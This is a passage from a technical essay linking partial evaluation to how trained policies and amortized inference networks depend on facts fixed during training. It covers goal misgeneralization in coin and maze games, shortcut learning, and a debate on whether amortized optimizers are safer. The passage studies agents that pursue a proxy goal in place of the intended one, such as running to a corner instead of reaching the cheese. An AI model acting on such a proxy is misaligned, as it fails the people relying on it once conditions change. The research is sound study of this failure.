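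Polly's replacements go further because they do not fix the value of any input. The camera images are different on every run, so a binding-time analysis would label nearly all of the stereo computation dynamic, and the specializer would leave it in place. Texture and objects both varied in the lab, but the relation between them stayed the same. Coarse texture appeared where there were objects and not where there was bare floor, so a program could measure texture instead of detecting objects.

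A specializer that removes the test for negative numbers from an absolute-value program also relies on a property of a varying input, but the shortened program still uses that input. Polly's program instead used a different quantity from the one that mattered for the task, and the two agreed only in some environments.

These programs therefore fail in different ways. The cubing program cannot respond at all when the exponent changes. The robot Polly responded to changes in its surroundings, but it stopped for a band of sunlight as it would for a real obstacle. On an ordinary day in the lab, an observer could not have told whether Polly was avoiding objects or texture. A learned shortcut can likewise look like the intended behavior until conditions change.

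Specializing an agent to its environment also has a weaker justification than partial evaluation, where a specializer can justify its changes from the program and the fixed input alone. Horswill proves the relation between distance and image height from geometry, but the constraints are "partial theories of the environment", so designers have to test whether a particular building satisfies them.

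A learned policy's fixed assumptions can include relations between varying quantities as well as constant facts. Finding these assumptions requires identifying which features of the training environment never changed and which changed only together.

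## Whether training specializes a policy

Horswill started with a finished robot and worked out which facts about the building made it equivalent to a more general one. When an algorithm trains a policy, nobody chooses such facts, but the policy may come to rely on them all the same. The argument that it will do so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some fact c about the environment holds throughout training, or nearly so.
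2. Training cannot distinguish between policies that behave alike whenever c holds.
3. Learning favours policies that are easier to find or represent, and a policy that ignores c is often easier.
4. The learned policy therefore tends to depend on c without reading it.

No single source makes the whole argument. Most of the evidence concerns the claim that ignoring c is easier.

### A coin in a corridor

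An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either end. The corridor is short, so discounting makes no difference. During training the coin is on the right, except in a share α of episodes, when it is on the left. After deployment the coin is on the left in a share β of episodes.

One policy looks for the coin and goes to it, while another always goes right. We can compare them by their regret, which is how much a policy loses by not being the best one:

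regret of π = expected return of the best possible policy − expected return of π.

Going to the coin always earns 1, so its regret is 0. Always going right earns 1 − α in training, so its regret is α there and β in use. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.5, its regret rises from 0.02 in training to 0.5 in use, where the agent misses half of the coins even though its behavior hasn't changed.

The policies "go to the coin" and "always go right" are conditionally equivalent under the constraint that the coin is on the right. "Always go right" corresponds to the residual program, since it is what remains of "go to the coin" once the coin's position is fixed.

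### What training can detect

If α is 0, the two policies earn the same reward in every training episode and the second premise holds exactly. If α is 0.02, training contains only a little evidence against always going right. About half of the updates (0.98³² ≈ 0.52) involve no coin on the left if the algorithm updates the policy after every 32 episodes. The evidence still accumulates, since a million episodes would include about 20,000 with the coin on the left.

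Imperfect skill can also hide the difference. An agent that goes to the coin but turns the wrong way in 2% of episodes earns 0.98 in training, the same as an agent that always goes to the right. In use, the first agent still earns 0.98, while the second earns 0.5.

In practice, the share of training levels in which the proxy and true goals must differ to keep agents from pursuing the proxy varies between tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used standard training in three maze games, each with a proxy goal that matched the true goal in most levels. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and agents kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and exceptions in about 1% of levels were enough. The third game, which involved keys and chests, also needed about 10%.

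The results for the corner and the dish may differ because the corner is always in the same place, while an agent has to find the dish just as it has to find cheese. Ignoring the cheese would then simplify the policy more in the corner game. The experiments did not test this explanation.

### Whether ignoring a fact is easier

Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin because running to the end was easier to learn. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues followed such a preference through training. They trained a network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an empty 11-by-11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest.

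The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next it headed for the top-left region by a definite route, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. The policy that ignored the cheese came first even though it did badly in most episodes.

Elliott and colleagues also have a theory of why this happens. They consider an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all the policies a network can represent and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, the learner prefers whichever policy has the lower value of

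nG + λ log n,

where G is the policy's regret and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Roughly, λ reflects how precisely the network's parameters must be set to perform as well as that policy does. Regret counts for little at first, so a simple policy can beat a better but more complex one. The preference switches at the number of episodes n* for which

n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

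In the corridor, the difference in G is α. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula applies to both corridor policies and that the policy of going to the coin has a λ that is 1 higher. If α is 0.02, the learner switches to that policy after about 280 episodes. If α is 0.002, it switches after about 4,200, and if α is 0, it never switches.

Real training adjusts one set of parameters step by step, and nobody has proved how closely it follows this ideal. But in the grid experiments, estimates of λ rose sharply each time the regret fell, as the theory predicts.

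In an older paper, *QMDP-Net* (2017), Karkus, Hsu and Lee compared learning to act in one environment with learning to act in many. They trained networks to guide a simulated robot to a goal on a grid with obstacles. The robot had a map but was unsure of its position and could sense only the neighbouring cells. Every network learned by imitating successful runs of a planning algorithm called QMDP. One network, QMDP-net, had the algorithm's steps built into its layers and learned only the model it planned with. Another was a plain recurrent network, which has a memory but no built-in planner. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached the goal.

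| Network | New 10×10 grids | New 18×18 grids | New 30×30 grids | One fixed grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 87.8 | 35.8 | 16.4 | 98.0 |
| QMDP-net | 99.6 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

For the new grids, the networks were trained on 10,000 random layouts and tested on 500 others. On the fixed grid, only the start and goal varied. Learning a good policy for one layout was evidently far easier for the plain network than learning to use a map. Karkus and colleagues suggest that in a fixed environment a network can learn features of the best policy directly, such as going straight towards the goal.

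This supports the third premise, but Karkus and colleagues do not report testing a network on a different grid after training it on the fixed one, so the plain network may still have used the map to some extent. Which solution is easier to learn also depends on the network. For QMDP-net, which has a built-in planner, the general solution was about as easy to learn as the specialized one.

Sometimes the specialized solution is the harder one. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of examples. Each sequence followed a hidden rule, under which y was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise, and the network had to predict the next y. All the rules in training came from a fixed list of M.

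Ridge regression, a general method, estimates the weights from the examples and can handle rules that are not on the list. A specialized method compares the examples with each rule on the list, and it predicts better than ridge regression for those rules and worse for others. With very short lists, the networks learned the specialized method directly. With 362 rules or more, they ended up with something close to ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then shifted to the specialized method.

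Carroll and colleagues explain this with the same tradeoff between performance and complexity. The specialized method becomes more complex as the list grows, because the network has to store the rules. By their estimates, it became more complex than ridge regression at around the list length where the networks began to take the detour. Relying on a fact as short as "the coin is on the right" makes a policy simpler, but this may not hold when the policy has to store a long list of facts. Specializing a program can also make it larger, as the Copenhagen group found with its early residual programs, which were enormous.

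A policy does not come to depend on everything that stays constant during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When training placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, even though every training coin had been in that region. Presumably, once a policy has to look for the coin, looking only in that region is no simpler than looking everywhere. A fact is likely to become a fixed assumption only if relying on it makes the policy simpler.

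### What a robust agent must encode

Two theorems establish what must be true of an agent that copes with change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. The environment is a set of variables that influence one another. A shift alters a variable by a rule that does not depend on the others, such as setting it to a constant, moving an object by a fixed distance or turning every yes into a no. Shifts can also be mixed, so that each occurs with some probability. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies.

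Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture. Then, for almost all environments that meet two conditions, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's policy alone. The model covers every variable that affects the reward, and specifies which variables influence which and with what probabilities. It is exact when δ is 0, and for small δ the worst-case error in these probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

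The two conditions are that the agent's decision does not change any part of the environment that affects the reward, and that no single policy is best for every distribution of the variables. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the reward varies but not its average.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches actions. Suppose the coin in the corridor is hidden, so the agent has to choose a direction without seeing it. In training, the coin is on the left with probability p. A shift then puts it on the left in a share q of episodes and leaves the rest unchanged, so the probability that it is on the left becomes q + (1 − q)p. The best policy goes right until this probability reaches ½ and then goes left. If p is 0.02, it switches at q ≈ 0.49, and an observer who knows the value of q at the switch can calculate p.

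An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might already switch at q ≈ 0.44, and the observer would then estimate p at about 0.11. An agent that always goes right never switches, so the observer can't learn anything about p from its behaviour. Its regret is 1 when q is 1.

If the agent can see the coin, going to the coin is best under every distribution, so the second condition fails and the theorem does not apply. The agent can then handle any change in the coin's position without knowing how often the coin is on each side.

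The theorem therefore shows only that, in an environment that meets its conditions, an agent whose policy does not encode an approximate causal model must exceed the regret bound under at least one shift in the set. The theorem does not identify that shift, and the agent may never encounter it. The result also applies to an agent that does not know which shift has occurred, since knowing would only make its task easier.

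Most reinforcement learning tasks do not meet the first condition, because actions change the state on which later rewards depend. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to such tasks in an earlier paper. Their *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) builds on that work and describes a planner that assigns probabilities jointly to the possible states and shifts, and updates them with each observation. Such a planner treats c as a dynamic input even when it cannot observe c directly.

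The other theorem concerns new goals in a single environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, where n is greater than 1, or a choice between such sequences.

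Suppose that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this bound is about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501. The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. The observer has the agent choose between making an outcome happen at most k times in a series of attempts and making it happen more than k times. The k at which the agent switches indicates how likely the outcome is.

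Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals need not encode any such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. It also shows that the result holds for agents that succeed on a much smaller set of goals.

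Neither theorem rules out specialization. The result about goals does not cover a policy trained for a single goal, and an agent can encode a model that it cannot update. We can infer from the cubing program's outputs that its exponent is 3, but the program cannot accept a different one. Similarly, an agent could store the best action for every goal under one set of transition probabilities and keep using those actions after the probabilities changed. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

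### Was there a general program to specialize?

A specializer starts with a general program, but reinforcement learning often starts with a network whose parameters are random, so "specialization" is often the wrong word for the training process. Horswill's method can still be used because it works on finished agents and doesn't require a general program to have come first. In the corridor, the single step from "go to the coin" to "always go right" shows what the policy depends on, but doesn't explain how training produced it.

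In some cases a general program came first. The planner that Karkus and colleagues used as an expert could work with any map, and the plain network trained on one grid learned to reproduce the planner's moves on that grid. Carroll and colleagues' networks, given lists of intermediate length, came close to a general method before they specialized. But training produced this specialization by adjusting parameters, not by working out parts of a program in advance.

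### Approximate equivalence

Training offers no guarantee like the specialization equation. Even on its own fixed grid, the plain recurrent network failed in 2% of trials. Training also optimizes average performance, so a policy may do badly in rare situations even when c still holds.

We could loosen the definition and call two policies equivalent to within ε, given c, if their expected returns differ by at most ε in every environment where c holds. The errors add up along a derivation, so after k steps the returns could differ by as much as kε, and a long derivation may guarantee very little.

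If a policy fails in 5% of episodes after c changes, the change may not have caused those failures. To find out, an experimenter first needs to know how often the policy failed while c still held.

### When the changed fact is still visible

An agent trained with the coin on the right can still see a coin placed on the left, whereas the cubing program has no input for the exponent. The fourth step of the argument, that the policy depends on c without reading it, may therefore be too strong.

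Suppose a unit in a neural network computes w × input + b, where the input is 1 when the coin is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. If the coin is always on the right in training, the unit always computes w + b. Training can then determine only the sum of w and b, much as early data on an epidemic determined only the difference between two rates.

A sum of 2 could come from a w of 0 and a b of 2, in which case the unit ignores the coin. It could also come from a w of 2 and a b of 0, in which case moving the coin to the left changes the unit's output from 2 to 0. The two units give the same output throughout training. The second one reads the coin's position, but no training episode tested whether its response to a coin on the left was useful.

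The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the learned policy works while c holds and that nothing in training favored an appropriate response to a change in c. When c changes, the policy may keep behaving as before, as the CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* typically did when the coin moved, or it may respond arbitrarily.

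## Amortized inference and its fixed model and prior

When a fixed fact changes, it is hard to tell whether a policy is carrying on as before or responding arbitrarily unless we know what a general program would have done. The difference is easier to study in Bayesian inference, because it is a general method with clearly separate inputs and statisticians now train neural networks to replace it. For simple problems, they can calculate the exact answers under the old and new conditions and compare the network's answer with both.

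### Two fixed inputs and one that varies

Bayesian inference estimates an unknown quantity θ from data x. It needs a model, p(x | θ), which specifies how probable each possible set of data is for each value of θ. It also needs a prior, p(θ), which specifies how plausible each value of θ is before the data arrive. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data:

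p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(x),

where p(x) is the overall probability of the data. We can treat the whole calculation as a program, infer(model, prior, x). Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a common algorithm for difficult cases, explores possible values of θ and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It works for a wide range of models and priors, but it has to start again for every new set of data.

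A scientist with thousands of data sets and only one model can avoid most of this repetition through amortized inference. The scientist picks a value of θ at random from the prior, uses the model to simulate data x from it, and repeats this many times. A network q(θ | x) then learns to turn data into a distribution over θ by minimizing the loss

L(q) = −E[log q(θ | x)],

where E is the average over the simulated pairs. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the θ that actually produced x.

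Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, derive this loss from the goal of matching q to the exact posterior. They measure the mismatch by the average of log p(θ | x) − log q(θ | x), where θ follows the posterior. If the data come from the assumed model and prior, training doesn't require samples from the posterior, because drawing θ from the prior and then simulating x gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing x first and then θ from its posterior. The term log p(θ | x) doesn't depend on q, so it can be dropped, which leaves the loss above.

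The model and the prior therefore affect the network only through the simulations. In the language of partial evaluation, they are static inputs, the data are the dynamic input, and the trained network is the residual program. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) use similar language in *BayesFlow 2*, a paper on a software library for amortized inference, when they write of the need to "compile" computations into estimators that answer almost instantly. However, the network learns from examples and is not produced by a specializer that rewrites the MCMC algorithm, so training aims for agreement with infer(model, prior, x) but does not guarantee it.

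### A worked example

Suppose x is a single measurement of θ, with random noise of variance s. The prior is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, written N(m, v). The posterior is then also normal, with

mean = (m/v + x/s) / (1/v + 1/s) and variance = 1 / (1/v + 1/s).

If the prior is N(0, 1) and the noise variance is 1, the posterior given a measurement x has mean x/2 and variance ½. A network trained perfectly to output the posterior mean would halve the measurement. Neither the prior nor the noise variance appears explicitly in this rule, just as the exponent 3 does not appear in x × x × x. They also cannot be recovered from the rule, because a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 4 would give the same mean.

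If the scientist starts measuring a different population, for which the right prior is N(5, 1), the correct posterior mean for x = 6 is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, but the learned rule still gives 3. It also gives a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the correct mean is about 3.5 standard deviations from the network's estimate. The rule's estimate is 2.5 too low for every measurement, and its average squared error rises from 0.5 to 6.75. Raising x by 1 still correctly raises the estimate by ½.

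An exact algorithm would also return 3 if the scientist forgot to change the prior. But the scientist could then change the prior and run the algorithm again, whereas this network doesn't take the prior as an input.

A fixed prior can also make a network more accurate. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, trained networks to estimate 20 regression coefficients from only 10 to 30 observations. In each run, every set of coefficients came from a fixed list. With five sets on the list, their best network had an average squared error of 0.04, compared with 5.0 for ridge regression, which does not use the list. With 50 sets, the errors were 2.4 and 4.8, and a simpler network did worse than ridge regression. The test problems used the same list as the training problems, so the results do not show how accurate the networks would be on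 other coefficients.

### Outdated answers and extrapolation errors

The rule x/2 describes a perfect network. Under the old prior, measurements have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so only about one simulation in 90,000 gives an x above 6. The loss is an average over simulations, so errors near x = 6 barely affect it, and a real network might return something very different from 3 there.

The network can therefore be wrong in two ways. It can give an outdated answer, which is the correct posterior for the old model and prior, or it can make an extrapolation error and return something different from that posterior. If the network in the example returned 1.8, it would be 3.7 below the correct value of 5.5. The outdated prior would account for 2.5 of the difference, and extrapolation for the other 1.2.

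Because the specialization equation holds for every value of the dynamic input, an exactly specialized program can err under distribution shift only by giving outdated answers. Amortized networks can also make another kind of error, which Kühmichel and colleagues explain by comparison with MCMC. A converged MCMC run returns the posterior for the assumed model, even if that model describes reality poorly. An amortized network can drift away from this posterior when real data differ from the simulations it was trained on, and its output may not correspond to any coherent use of Bayes' rule.

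Researchers can isolate extrapolation errors only by comparing the network with an exact method that uses the same model, prior and data. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues made this comparison in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025), using the example above extended to ten dimensions. They trained a network on 1,024 simulated pairs and tested it on data in which all ten coordinates were close to the same value. When that value was 2, the exact posterior had a mean of about 1 and a variance of ½ in every coordinate, but the network's posterior collapsed to a variance of zero. The network also failed at larger values.

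The test data were not especially extreme. Each coordinate was only 1.4 standard deviations from its average in the simulations, and about 3% of simulated points would lie at least as far from the centre. But those points are scattered in every direction, so very few of the network's 1,024 training examples fall near the test data.

The same network could learn the right answers with a different loss. Bayes' rule implies that p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(θ | x) equals p(x) for every θ. Mishra and colleagues replaced the exact posterior with q and penalized the network when this ratio varied with θ. The penalty does not require the true θ, so they could apply it to unlabelled data. With 32 unlabelled points centred on 3, the network became almost exact, even for data far from anything in its training.

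But the penalty still uses the old prior, so even a network that satisfied it perfectly would return 3 for x = 6. The method can therefore remove extrapolation errors but not outdated answers.

Mishra and colleagues found the same problem with real data on air travel from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. They modelled the yearly change in passenger numbers and compared their network with Stan, a standard MCMC program. For the parameter that measures how strongly each year's change depends on the previous one, the network's estimates differed from Stan's by 0.153 on average. Adding the penalty with data from eight of the countries reduced the difference to 0.031, and using all 15 reduced it to 0.001. Both methods assumed the same model and prior, so a poor choice of model can't explain the original difference.

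More simulations do not necessarily make a network reliable. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, used 100,000 simulations for each of four problems in which the test data departed from the assumptions. They scored how often the network's ranges contained the true values, with 0 for good calibration and negative scores for overconfidence. The standard network scored between −0.29 and −0.45. In the problem where it scored −0.29, only the prior had changed. The network was trained on simulations of the Galaxy's general population of stars, then tested on a stream of stars with few heavy elements, which few of the simulations resembled. Because the scores compare the network's ranges with the true values and not with an exact posterior, they do not separate errors caused by the outdated prior from extrapolation errors.

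O'Callaghan and colleagues also tried the penalty on varying ratios, and it lowered the score on the stars to −0.49. They had to use a learned approximation of p(x | θ) in the penalty, and Mishra and colleagues had already found that this made the method less robust. So the success in ten dimensions may depend on knowing the model exactly.

Some changes do much less harm. Shreshtth and colleagues tested networks on regression problems with ten kinds of noise. Their best network's squared error was 1.7 with normal noise, about the same with skewed noise, and 3.4 with two-peaked noise, the worst case. The paper doesn't make clear which kinds of noise the networks were trained on, so this is only weak evidence that they can handle new ones.

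These results qualify the comparison with partial evaluation, because the data are a dynamic input only within the range that the simulations covered well. The model and prior determine that range, so a change in the prior can make the answers for the old prior wrong and also produce data for which the network never properly learned those answers. Tests that compare new data with the simulations can help detect data outside the range, and some networks avoid part of the problem by taking the prior as an input.

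### Reuse and limited capacity

People also seem to reuse inferences. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) asked 146 people to judge whether officers in a small military hierarchy had taken a bribe and defected. The general at the top defected with probability 0.5. Each of the other officers defected with probability 0.7 if their superior had, and 0.3 otherwise.

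In one question, participants judged how likely a middle-ranking officer was to defect, given what two subordinates had done. In a harder question, they judged the general, given what the same two subordinates and another middle-ranking officer had done. One way to answer the harder question is to work out the first officer's probability of defecting and use it to judge the general. Half of the participants saw the easier question first, and half saw it second.

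Gershman and Goodman inserted each person's answer to the easier question into the calculation for the harder one. The result predicted the person's answer to the harder question if the easier one had come first (a correlation of 0.28), but not if it had come later (−0.11). In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when the easier one came first, relative to a similar question with no reusable part. The correlation is modest, but order had no such effect on a control question.

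A remembered inference can become outdated, just as a network can. If both subordinates defected, the probability that their superior did is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If the officers' probabilities changed from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the right answer would be about 69%, but someone relying on memory would still answer 84%. The experiments kept the probabilities constant, so they did not test this.

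Reuse can cause errors even when nothing changes, if the system is too limited to treat different cases differently. Suppose a scientist with the prior N(0, 1) uses a precise instrument with noise variance 1 and a crude one with noise variance 9. The correct estimates are x/2 and x/10. A very small network that cannot take the instrument into account has to multiply every measurement by the same number w. The value with the lowest average squared error is

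w = 1 / (1 + average noise variance).

If 90% of the training measurements are crude, w is about 0.11. For a precise measurement of 6, the network then estimates 0.65 instead of 3, giving too little weight to the data. If 90% are precise, w is about 0.36. For a crude measurement of 6, the network then estimates 2.1 instead of 0.6, giving too little weight to the prior. The prior and both instruments are the same in each case, and only the mix of measurements differs. A limited network can therefore also depend on how often each kind of measurement occurs in training.

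### Agents that infer before they act

Some policies have to perform inference to act well. In meta-training, an agent practises on many related tasks to learn to adapt quickly to new ones. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its memory changes as it makes observations.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether meta-trained agents learn to follow Bayes' rule. They used 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, the agent predicted the next observation in a sequence, such as a series of coin tosses. In the other four, it repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had its own hidden parameters, such as the coin's bias, drawn from a prior that stayed the same throughout training.

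The trained agents behaved almost exactly like agents that compute the optimal answer, and they seemed to carry similar information. In the coin-tossing task, an optimal agent needs to remember only the number of heads and tails. Mikulik and colleagues trained a separate network to translate the learned agents' memory states into the optimal agents' states, and the translated states led to nearly the same outputs. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, perhaps because the learned agents also kept unnecessary details such as the order of the tosses. However, even untrained agents often matched well on the lever tasks, because a large random network tends to give each history its own state, from which another network can recover the totals. A close match between memory states alone therefore does not show that an agent has learned Bayes' rule.

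One of the prediction tasks used the same prior and noise variance as the worked example, but included repeated measurements of the same θ. After n measurements with average x̄, the optimal estimate is n × x̄/(n + 1). If the prior changed from N(0, 1) to N(5, 1), the correct estimate would become (5 + n × x̄)/(n + 1). The old rule's estimate would be 2.5 too low after one measurement but only 0.24 too low after 20. With enough measurements, an adaptive agent can therefore overcome an outdated prior if it keeps following the rule on unfamiliar data.

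More data would not correct every fixed assumption. In these tasks, θ never changes during an episode, so the optimal agent gives old and new measurements equal weight. If θ jumped from about 0 to about 5 after ten measurements, the agent would still estimate it at about 2.4 after ten more.

An outdated prior can also affect which data an agent collects. In one of the lever tasks, the first lever usually gave a reward more often than the second, with average probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓. If someone swapped the levers after training, an agent that was optimal for the old task would still start with the first lever. It would not try the better one until the first had failed at least twice.

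Mikulik and colleagues did not change the priors after training, so it is unclear how closely their agents would match these predictions. They did run the agents for 30 steps, ten more than in training, and the agents still performed well. They also note that the match with Bayes' rule depends on whether the network can represent the optimal policy and whether training finds it. When they replaced the agents' memory with a short window of recent observations, performance fell sharply.

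### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge extends the idea of amortization to agents in general in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at an AI safety company. A direct optimizer, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves, works out a response when it meets a situation. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to good responses and then applies it. One reader found the essay's equations confusing and suggested simpler ones, which amount to:

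direct: g(x) = the response y with the lowest cost in situation x

amortized: g(x) = f(x), where training chose f to have the lowest average error on examples.

In reinforcement learning, planners are direct optimizers, while policies that act without planning are amortized. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, searches through possible Go moves, using learned networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

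A direct optimizer uses the reward to choose every action, so a new reward can change its behaviour at once. In an amortized agent, the reward adjusts the policy only during training, which makes it a static input in the terms of partial evaluation. Direct optimizers can also have outdated assumptions, but a planner with an outdated map needs only a new map, while an amortized policy might need retraining.

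Millidge argues that amortized agents are probably safer because their behaviour in new situations should stay close to their past behaviour. Millidge also expects that researchers could predict this behaviour before deployment using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. A reader objected that scaling laws describe performance on the training distribution, and that nobody can list all the distributions a system might meet. The network that collapsed in ten dimensions supports the objection. Its answers were worse than outdated, and its results on typical simulations did not indicate how it would behave elsewhere.

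Several readers questioned how sharp the distinction is, since a network trained as an amortized optimizer might learn to search internally. Millidge accepts this possibility but considers it difficult for networks that perform a fixed number of steps without loops. One reader replied that nobody knows what kind of network a search requires. Others pointed out that language models can reason in steps by reading their own earlier output, and that people can build planners around them.

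Another reader doubted that amortized agents would avoid the dangerous solutions that a direct optimizer might find. With enough computing power, developers could generate vast amounts of training data, and the agent would learn to produce dangerous solutions unless developers filtered them out of that data. Even an amortized policy that generalizes perfectly is only as safe as the behaviour it learned.

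An amortized policy is also easy to mistake for a planner. One reader argued that training could produce rules of thumb that only look goal-directed, in reply to a claim that language models must be doing something like search because they imitate goal-directed people so well. An agent following such rules could pursue a goal competently without ever comparing its actions against that goal.

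## Shortcut learning, when a correlated feature replaces the intended one

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) introduced the term shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that looks like the intended behaviour on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, an image recognition network that has seen cows mostly in fields may learn to detect grass, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Another network described a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

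Testing a network on more pictures like those it was trained on does not reveal a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on new pictures with the same layout. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, the network did no better than guessing, so it had evidently learned to sort by location. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

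### A fixed relation between varying features

A shortcut depends on a fixed relation between two features, rather than on one feature that never changes. The robot Polly relied on such a relation when it used texture to detect obstacles. If every training picture showed grass, grass could not help a network tell cows from other animals. But if grass appears only with cows, and cows only with grass, the rules "say cow if there is a cow" and "say cow if there is grass" are conditionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same answers as long as that relation holds.

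Unlike a policy facing a changed constant, a network that relies on grass to recognize cows has been trained on pictures with and without grass. If it ignores the cow completely, it will give a picture of a cow on a beach the same answer it learned for other pictures without grass.

A shortcut feature can also be related to the label indirectly. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on images from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common in some hospitals than others.

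### Reliable features and easy ones

Training allows a shortcut when the correlated feature perfectly predicts the right answer, but a network may also rely on a shortcut when a more reliable feature is present. To help explain this, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

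Hermann and colleagues independently varied how well a feature predicts the class and how available it is. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had 100 input values, each a mixture of two hidden numbers. The sign of one number, the core feature, matched the class in 90% of examples. The sign of the other, the shortcut, matched it less often. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its number by up to 64 before mixing, which adds no information about the class.

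Suppose the shortcut matches the class in 85% of examples. A classifier that follows only the core feature is right 90% of the time. We can calculate from the experiment's distributions that the best possible classifier is right about 91% of the time and weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut. When the shortcut was 64 times larger, the trained networks relied on it more than the best classifier would, and this excess was greater in deeper networks. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, were relatively unbiased.

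The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour was a clue to the class. When the circle covered four times as much of the picture as the square, a standard image network relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was the more reliable clue. This may be why networks often use the background of a photograph, which usually covers a larger area than the object.

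Outside such experiments, the two properties are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the right answer more often. A network may therefore rely on a more reliable shortcut both because it gives better answers and because the network learns it sooner.

### Why the shortcut comes first

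LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a small network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn a shortcut first and then fail to learn the intended rule. SGD, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on batches of examples.

Each input in the task is a list of d values, all of them +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third value is the shortcut, which equals the right answer in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining values are random.

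The proof follows the network's weights through training:

1. At first the network's outputs are close to zero, so every example pulls on the weights about equally hard. Most examples pull towards using the third value, because it usually equals the answer.
2. The first value alone says nothing about the answer, and neither does the second, so the pulls towards using either one by itself cancel out. The network gets a push towards XOR only where a neuron already happens to combine the two values. This push is weaker by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 if the input has 10,000 values.
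3. Both features then grow in proportion to their size, so the shortcut's head start compounds. Soon the network bases nearly all its answers on the third value.
4. The network is now right about most examples, and as it becomes more confident about them, they stop pulling on the weights. If exceptions are rare enough, they pull too weakly to change the outcome, and the network almost stops learning XOR.

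LaBonte and Muthukumar trained the network on as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on those that don't.

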